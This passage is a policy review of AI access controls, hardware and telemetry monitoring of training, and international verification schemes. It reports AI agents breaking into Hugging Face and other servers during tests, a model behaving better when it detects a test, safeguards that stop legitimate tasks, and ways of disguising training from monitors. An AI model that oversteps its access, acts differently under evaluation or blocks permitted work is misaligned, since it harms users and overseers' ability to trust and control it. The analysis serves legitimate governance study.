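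| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of a security programme or a testing record |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems; a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking repairs | Organisations and adults | Identity check, hardware security key for individuals; organisations describe their work |
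| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | Organisations | Details of the organisation, its skills and its planned work |

These companies ask for more proof of purpose than Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to collect. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show, for example, a current security certificate and a redacted report of an earlier test. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A criminal could forge some of this evidence, so Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry.

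Developers can also check what customers do afterwards. A cloud company does not see its customers' code, but a developer that runs the model receives every request. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. This is much more intrusive than recording chip-hours for billing. If a bank asks the model about unrepaired flaws in its own systems, Anthropic keeps a record of them for a month. Some customers are already exempt from retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated checks on data in the customer's own storage.

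Verified and ordinary customers may use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards block or limit work in risky areas. The scheme therefore depends on the filters as much as on the identity checks. When OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model lets through.

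### Who is left out

Independent researchers are the most disadvantaged, because neither company accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers and the lower tier may add little for difficult work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained version in the Red tier, completed 95%.

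In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue. It now says on its help page that Astra refuses Blue users less often only if their organisation is approved for Red, and that GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access.

Young firms can also have trouble qualifying. For example, two certified testers who founded a company eight months ago could qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if the firm had a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Otherwise, it would need to have been in business for at least a year. In the meantime, the founders could apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days.

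In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic gave further reasons for refusing organisations. It considers whether a customer's government could force the customer to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and rejects anyone under 18.

Applicants have little recourse after a refusal. OpenAI tells them that its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. After a fault in its verification process, the company removed access from some individual Blue users and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days but can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A bank may explain as little when it closes an account, but the customer can usually find another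 bank, whereas few developers offer models this capable.

Governments can also limit access. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5, then restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government approved and lifted export controls on the model.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it feared that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The block also affected harmless users, such as students revising for exams. Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life scientists, but it helps only those who can prove what they do.

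Even so, these programmes require proof of identity from far fewer people than the 2024 cloud proposal would have. An ordinary programmer can still ask the public models to review code and repair known flaws without joining one. The requirements affect people whose work looks like an attack, and the larger employers among them can meet them most easily.

### What a capability test can miss

Requirements based on capability tests avoid the main fault of those based on training compute, because they can cover a dangerous model that took little computing to train and exempt a large but weak one. The difficulties are deciding when to test, who should run the test and what it should measure.

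By the time a developer can test a model, the weights are already worth stealing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that risks grow while a company develops and tests models internally. Testing unfinished versions helps, and OpenAI tightened Astra's security before release for that reason. But tests take a few days and an SL5 data centre takes years to build, so a developer cannot wait for the results. It has to forecast them and prepare early, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4. Planned training compute is useful for that forecast, though it is a poor measure of the finished model.

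The tests can also do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

Under these voluntary frameworks, the developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and loses revenue if release is delayed. That gives it a reason to find that a model falls just short of the threshold. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra shows that a company can act against that interest, but OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Different companies can also treat the same doubt differently, as Astra and Mythos 5 suggest.

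MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, had only the public evidence to work from when it reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1. It pointed out how heavily the finding depends on tests that need many hours of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, which asks a model to design RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Human trials are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, whereas a computer can run a hacking test overnight. Researchers also cannot ask a model to make a new weapon and see whether it works, so they have to infer the danger from safer tasks.

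A low score may not mean that a model lacks ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced security requests, but after OpenAI trained the same model further, it answered 95% of them. Part of that training added skill, and part only reduced refusals. A thief with the weights could also train the model further, so testers need to use a version without safeguards and try training it themselves. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, as Kaplan noted of Claude Fable 5.2.

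Once Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Test makers therefore have to keep writing harder questions and keep them out of training data, which is more work than counting operations.

Safeguards against real dangers also affect legitimate users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through another company's software stops.

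## Experiments in identifying AI training without reading customer data

Unlike a developer that serves its own model, a cloud company does not see its customers' requests or code. Yet some rules, such as the exemption for recommender systems in the export rule of November 2026, depend on what the company's chips are doing.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether physical measurements such as power draw and temperature could fill part of this gap. They tried to distinguish AI training from inference and from non-AI work. These categories are too broad to separate a recommender from a chatbot, or a dangerous model from a harmless one.

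### Why training looks different from outside

Running a finished language model, called inference, takes a forward pass, in which the chip puts text through the model's layers to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights in memory. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it.

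When many chips train one model, they have to wait for the slowest chip, exchange results and start the next step at the same moment. Their power use therefore rises and falls in unison, about once a second. Power use is less regular during inference because requests arrive at random times and differ in length.

### Nine readings from inside the chip

Nvidia chips produce readings of their own condition, which data centres use to maintain them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings: how busy the processor is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Recording each one once a second did not measurably slow the job running on the chip.

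The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised what the chip was doing.

A reading of how hard a chip is working at one moment is not enough to identify training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 difficult non-training set-ups, and 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. They therefore looked at changes over time, dividing the readings into 30-second windows and calculating 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 simple decision trees, then classified each window. They tested it on runs that were not used to build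 it.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (the false-positive rate). When the researchers trained it on eight of the chip models, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

Disguised training was harder to recognise. The classifier recognised every disguise that it had learned from, and it was 95.2% accurate on average against unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises by someone who had studied its inner workings. Training on several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for oversight of frontier models, which nobody can train on a single chip.

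However, the largest test used eight chips in one machine, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The test runs averaged under three minutes. Rahman and Tajdari staged them all and acknowledge leaving out common kinds of work, such as chat services with many simultaneous users and the processing of large data sets. Real customers' jobs could easily set off more false alarms than the staged ones did.

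The result also depends on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer normally cannot alter them, because the provider controls the machine's underlying software. A company that runs its own data centre controls that software and could send an inspector invented figures. The method therefore works better for a cloud company checking its customers than for a government checking Google.

### A probe on one chip's power cable

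In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the cables that supply power to a single H200 chip, instead of using the chip's own reports. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the changing current, and they sampled its signal ten million times a second. An inspector who owned such a probe would not have to rely on the operator's software.

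They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models, each running inference and three forms of training, and from 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted traces from models it was not trained on into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The optimiser update was the most useful sign of training. During this step, which inference lacks, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use dips briefly. Keeping only one sample in 256 hardly changed the results, which suggests that a cheaper probe might be enough.

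Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When trained on three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of recordings that used the fourth in three cases out of four. In the remaining case it caught 48% to 88%, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would be expensive to keep up for a three-month run.

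All of this evidence comes from one chip. An inspector would also need access to the building and probably a continuous presence there. Fitting and guarding probes on 50,000 chips would take a lot of work, although an inspector could check a sample.

### A meter for the whole data centre

A meter on a building's main supply cable is much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm in power use during large-scale training. The paper cites estimates that power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the researchers measured a swing of only a few watts out of 370, because it has no other chips to wait for.

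The rhythm also drifts as parts overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to track a faint signal as its frequency changes.

In tests, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Only one of eight kinds of disguise seriously weakened the method, hiding training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In experiments with a model of only 30 million parameters, disguised training needed at least 81% more computing to reach the same quality, but the increase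 could be different for frontier models.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the recordings because companies keep measurements of whole data centres secret. Published measurements support the training half of the simulation, but the researchers had to design the inference half themselves.

Other loads can produce the same rhythm, including repetitive scientific programs, large batches of inference and the chip's own power management. A data centre might also install batteries to even out its demand and protect the grid, which would remove the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

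The simulated building also had one job that took 90% of its computing power. In a commercial cloud, hundreds of customers may share a building with none dominating, and a meter on the main cable cannot show which of them is training. The meter also cannot show the size of the training run, so a facility allowed to train small models could set off the alarm while training lawfully.

| Study | Sensor | Evidence | Main result | Who could falsify the readings? |
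|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings inside the chip, once a second | 1,404 short runs on up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy per 30-second window | Whoever controls the machine's software |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 930 five-second traces from one H200 | 97% accuracy per trace | Whoever controls the probe |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's supply | Simulated power data | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms, per five minutes | Whoever controls the meter |

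### How many alarms would be false

Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. In a cloud company's records, training that a rule covers would be far rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false. The example below uses invented numbers of jobs and assumes that the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, measured on 30-second windows, also hold for whole jobs.

| | Screening every job | Screening very large jobs |
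|---|---|---|
| Jobs screened | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Training jobs that the rule covers | 1,000 | 200 |
| True alarms (98.9% of covered jobs) | 989 | 198 |
| False alarms (3.06% of the rest) | 30,600 | 55 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3% | 78% |

With the same classifier, almost every alarm is false in the first column and most are correct in the second. Someone has to follow up each alarm, perhaps by asking the customer to explain the job or by inspecting the code. Screening every job would flag more than 30,000 innocent jobs to find fewer than 1,000 real cases. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured, without the classifier missing any more training.

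The first column is also too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the 1,000 covered jobs are the only training jobs. Students, hospitals and start-ups train small models all the time. If 100,000 of the million jobs were lawful small training runs, the classifier would correctly recognise nearly all of them as training and add about 99,000 useless alarms. Fewer than 1% of all alarms would then concern a job that the rule covers. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because it would still flag small training runs, which the rule does not cover.

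A provider can use the chip numbers and hours in its billing records to set aside small jobs, then apply telemetry to the rest. Very large jobs also run for longer, so the provider can combine many measurements before it raises an alarm. At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, a data centre with nothing to detect would set off almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's recordings into one decision and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A ten-minute job is too short for this approach.

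The arithmetic therefore favours graded monitoring, even apart from privacy. But the provider then ignores all smaller training runs, including any that are part of a larger one.

### Training split among accounts and providers

Compute structuring would defeat a filter based on the size of individual jobs. A customer might train a model in stages under different accounts, or train copies at several sites at once and combine the results. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch both if they kept the right records and shared them.

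In the proposed method, each provider first sorts its own jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the parts of a split job would fall under it. The proposed limit is 10<sup>24</sup> for a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

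The next step is to add up the computing used by each customer's suspicious jobs, whether they run one after another or run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The customer faces an inspection if the total passes the legal threshold or the computing is fast enough to reach it within a few years. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can disguise training by adding other work but cannot remove the operations training needs, so the total never looks smaller than it is.

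Their argument holds only if fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and those providers know who their customers are and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The developer must also want its model within about 18 months, since one that takes three years or more will have fallen behind. Heim and colleagues agree that a single provider can fairly easily spot a job split among its own data centres, but they expect this to be much harder across providers, which would have to pool their data.

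Seferis and Fist would replace legal names with customer codes in the shared records. This protects a medium-sized customer reasonably well, but a record of 48,000 chips running for 60 days would reveal that the customer was one of a handful of companies, even without its name.

They prefer false alarms to missed training and think the extra inspections are affordable because few companies can finance a frontier model. This is a fair argument for the inspections. If the speed limit allowed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in four years, a customer would need about 2,000 H100s working at 40% of peak speed to trigger an inspection, which costs close to $90 million a year at $5 per chip-hour. The record keeping would affect many more customers. A job of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 290 H100s for 100 days and costs $3.5 million, and fast connections between machines are enough to mark a weather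 simulation as potential training. A company could therefore have its jobs in a shared register for years without coming close to an inspection.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if separate sites can train one model while exchanging almost no data. They doubted that such training would work at the frontier, because the experiments they considered had used 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters.

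Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less confident. Newer methods let small groups of chips work independently for longer and exchange much less data, and researchers have used them on a 72-billion-parameter model. Rahman used published experiments to estimate the cost of passing each legal threshold using only sites too small to require registration under any proposed rule. The hardware would cost about $31 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $3.8 billion for 10<sup>26</sup>. Training would also be wasteful, as the 10<sup>26</sup> model would be only about as good as one trained in a normal data centre with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

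A determined company could afford to hide at the European threshold but would probably find it cheaper to comply at the American one. These are extrapolations, and they assume a developer that buys its own chips. A developer that rented chips would leave a bill at every provider, and Seferis and Fist want to collect that evidence. Rahman recommends tracking chip sales, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts, and requiring owners to register clusters by total memory as well as speed, because memory limits the size of model that a small site can train.

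### Proofs that the chip signs

Where an inspector cannot trust the provider or the owner, the chip itself could produce figures that neither can alter. This is called attestation, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it works:

1. The chip generates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one.
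2. Meters inside the chip count its activity, ideally within a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or change.
3. The chip uses the private key to calculate a signature from the measurements.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a figure, the check fails.

Signed counts of operations could replace the developers' own totals in the European and Californian rules, but they do not show whether the developer has reported every chip. A company could submit valid signatures from 20,000 chips and leave out another 10,000 that worked on the same model, so the inspector also needs proof of which chips were connected. O'Gara and colleagues consider such proof a separate mechanism with its own unsolved problems.

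Attestation would also make telemetry more trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari think a classifier used against the owner of a data centre would need readings that the owner cannot change, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that nobody has replaced the classifier with a more lenient one.

Confidential computing relies on the same kind of protected area. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a customer might use it to show, without handing over the model, that a safety test had taken place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, the version on Nvidia's chips did not support jobs on several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

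Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. An attempt to open the case would erase the chip's keys and could permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their records into a single signed statement, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained the model.

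That would suit a graded rule well. A drug company could prove that it was below a threshold and reveal nothing else, whereas today it would have to show someone its bills. But the proposal is still a design, and the company would need new chips because the millions already in use have no guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security or on the complexity of the rules they can check.

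The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a set size without a licence, or by stopping the chip if its owner did not install an update every three months. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of governments. They also consider lighter rules for small users, such as only a cap on cluster size. A scheme that can turn off a customer's chips gives a government much more power over civilian computing than one that can only confirm the customer's statements.

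Proofs of training compute would not cover what people do with a finished model. Ansari rated 20 ways to oversee inference and found that the commercial technology needed for 15 of them was already in production. None was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. He also thinks that checking individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than checking training runs does.

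### What the readings can reveal

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model weights. The description is accurate, and this is the protection that matters for most customers, such as a hospital, whose power draw does not reveal patients' names.

Power and temperature readings can still reveal something about the model. *Energon* (2025) describes how one customer on a shared chip could use them to infer the design of another customer's model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements exposed a model's design and weights, and some of the text that users had sent. Those attacks generally used other kinds of measurements, or more detailed ones than a reading once a second. A probe that samples ten million times a second collects far more data that an attacker could exploit, so it may be the riskiest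 sensor for customers as well as the hardest for the operator to falsify.

A competitor or an investor would pay for a log of ordinary readings, even if nobody could reconstruct the model from it. The log shows when a company starts a large training run, how long the run lasts, and whether the company stops early and starts again. If the same chips later serve the public, it also shows roughly how demand grows. O'Gara and colleagues list trade secrets and government surveillance among the risks that need legal limits.

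A provider could protect customers by running the classifier on its own systems, keeping only the result and deleting the readings after a short period for appeals. The government would receive an alarm about a very large job but no second-by-second record of anyone's work. The provider would still have the readings for a time, and some providers, such as Google, compete with their customers.

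## Proposals for international monitoring of large AI clusters

A government that suspects a domestic cloud company of wrongdoing can question its staff, seize its records or fine it, but it has no such powers over a company in a rival country. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other had no hidden clusters and did no forbidden training on its declared ones. The pressure to monitor everything is strongest in this case, because one concealed project could make the agreement worthless.

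### Sampling chips to check a training limit

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for such checks. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The owner of the chips has to prove that it kept to a rule, and inspectors try to catch it cheating:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
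2. The owner saves a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The owner produces the transcript behind each hash. The two sides then test whether that training would really have led to those weights, using a method that keeps the transcript secret.
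5. Countries that make chips track who owns each one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The check works only if it is hard enough to fabricate a training history that ends in exactly the right weights, and nobody has yet proved that it is.

Sampling makes the design affordable, because one incriminating chip is enough. The number of chips to inspect each year is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

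Here p is the chance of success the inspectors want, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run. Shavit's example assumes ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. A developer could spread 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over a year on only about 106 of them. A chip that took part has a 95% chance of having saved a copy in the past month, so q is about one in 100,000. A 90% chance of catching the run then takes roughly 230,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this requires about 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had in 2021.

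The workload grows as the limit falls. For a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same formula gives 2.3 million inspections and 2,300 inspectors. A copy saved before the run crossed the limit cannot be used to prove a violation, so these odds apply only to runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit left personal computers out because he thought policing them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". His design also cannot detect small training runs, which he saw partly as a protection against authoritarian governments. He knew of no simple way to tell AI training from climate modelling on the same chips, so some chips would need an exemption and inspectors could verify only the rest. Telemetry has since made it easier to tell AI training from other work, at least in staged tests.

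### The proposed ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they fear it would escape human control and could cause human extinction. By "superintelligence" they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, whereas the US government uses the term for all AI.

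| Activity | Size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Other training | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Other training | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents, together or networked | Registration and a monitored site |
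| Holding AI chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Free |

Under this agreement, training DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) would be illegal, and training GPT-3 (about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) would need approval. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Many of these are free to download, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training rather than trying to withdraw them.

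A developer between the thresholds would have to submit its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing before it began. Officials would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so a developer could not lower its total by changing the number format.

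Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters, and would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Companies would still own their data centres. People could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT, though the chips running them would be subject to inspection. The coalition could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ban's threshold.

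### The thresholds in chips and days

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 trains with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed. One chip then does

1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day

| Total FLOP | H100-days | With 16 H100s | With 1,000 H100s | Rent at $5 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> (approval needed) | 117 | 7.3 days | 3 hours | $14,000 |
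| 10<sup>23</sup> (ban on further training) | 1,170 | 73 days | 28 hours | $140,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (ban on new models) | 11,700 | 2 years | 12 days | $1.4 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (Shavit's example) | 117,000 | 20 years | 117 days | $14 million |

At 40% of 16-bit speed, the rate used above for the European and American laws, each run takes 2.5 times as long and costs 2.5 times as much.

Many people could cross the lowest threshold. A university group with one server of eight H100s would do so in 15 days. The group would not have to register the server, but it would need an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the experiment. If the group bought eight B200s instead, the server would have a TPP of 288,000, above the cluster limit of about 253,000, and the group would have to move it to a monitored site. The US rule of November 2026 applies a threshold 47 times higher, and only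 to customers from Macau and the D:5 countries.

Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own that many. This protects hobbyists, but $500,000 is an ordinary equipment budget for a company or a large laboratory.

### Why the thresholds would have to keep falling

Better training methods would weaken these limits over time, as they weaken the European and American ones. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and Epoch AI's newer figure is sixfold. The computing needed for an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would drop below the reporting threshold in about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. To give the same protection at the slower rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to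 less than one after three. By then, inspectors would need to look inside ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The draft's figures reflect the methods of August 2025 and are already out of date. Sixteen months later, a ban of equal strength would start somewhere between 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, an amount of computing a company could buy for a few hundred thousand dollars.

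Lowering the threshold for oversight brings in more and more ordinary businesses and universities, but keeping it fixed misses a growing amount of dangerous work. Ansari cites a study in which Puri found that models well below current thresholds can pose serious risks. Puri also warned that simply lowering the thresholds would "significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases".

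Scher and colleagues would escape the dilemma by stopping the progress. Their proposed agreement bans research into much better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and faster AI chips, and forbids anyone to teach or publish such work. If it worked, this would keep the thresholds steady, but it would shift surveillance from machines to people. Governments would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills by interviewing them, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Developing a better training method also takes much less equipment than a frontier training run, so a secret research group would be harder to find than a secret data centre.

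The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accepts that older AI abilities will spread. It proposes checking only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggests that governments could raise the threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips. Running 2,000 H100s for 60 days comes to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The checks would be meant to show what the newest models can do while there is still time to prepare defences. This would leave universities alone, but it would not protect against an ability that nobody can defend against. If such abilities exist, the case for a ban is much stronger.

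Both approaches concentrate on large projects, though a finished model can be dangerous when run on only a few chips. Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that more dangerous models would also require controls on inference (running a model), which would be more invasive. AI agents have since broken into another company's servers, so an agreement negotiated now would probably have to cover inference too.

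### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues list four questions for inspectors to answer: whether the declared jobs happened as described, whether they followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst. The paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions, so one layer can make up for a failure in another. Ansari's taxonomy rates the technology behind the first three layers.

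| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved software and signs a record of its work | Commercial versions exist; versions that withstand a state need research |
| Taps on the network | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared jobs | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
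| Sensors outside the chip | Power readings and partial reruns show whether the declared jobs explain all the computing | Power meters are ready for rough estimates; reliable reruns need research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but depends on how well staff can lie |
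| National intelligence | Each country spies on the others | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Physical inspection is also possible today, though it takes a lot of staff. Ansari quotes an estimate that secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. He thinks chip production could spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder for governments to require metering from every maker, possibly just as the technology became available.

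An agreement signed now would rely mostly on human inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect them to be permanently on site at first, and would require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A cloud customer running a harmless job could therefore lose access because the verification methods were inadequate.

### Few chips and few factories

The best defence of these schemes is that AI chips, besides being scarce and expensive, come from very few factories. O'Gara and colleagues note that most companies in the supply chain are in countries allied with the United States. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. Governments could track new AI chips from a handful of plants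 without affecting the trade in phones, cars or games consoles.

Monitoring could also replace broader restrictions. The United States blocks many chip sales to China partly because it cannot see how buyers will use the chips. Shavit suggests, as do Baker and colleagues, that reliable checks would let the United States permit sales for harmless uses. Some buyers, such as a Chinese hospital, might accept inspections if they could not get chips otherwise.

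This defence is convincing for clusters of many thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit is 16. To enforce it, governments would need compulsory reports, sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, where they suspected concealment, police investigations. Scarcity justifies the scope that Baker and colleagues chose much better than it justifies a register of every cluster the size of a few servers.

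### Objections from critics and proponents

Some critics doubt that AI computing can be controlled separately from other computing. Mueller argues that it is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing networks in general. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The current counterargument is that frontier training still needs large, visible sites, though Ansari accepts that this could change within a decade if developers learn to train the best models across many small sites.

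A government with a list of clusters, training runs and AI researchers could use it against opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this but argue that the current path is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might hold power over it. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it distant or unlikely will see the surveillance as certain and the benefit as speculative. Scher and colleagues also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, which shows that such powers are feasible but will hardly reassure people who object to them.

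**Commercial secrets.** Under the proposed agreement, a German drug company training a medium-sized model would have to open its code and data to an international body that shares information on declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. The rules on logging and copying would help protect these secrets, but both countries have companies that compete with the German one. The RAND design would expose much less, because it would run the tests using confidential computing and release little more than "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues, however, expect that attackers could break into current versions of the technology.

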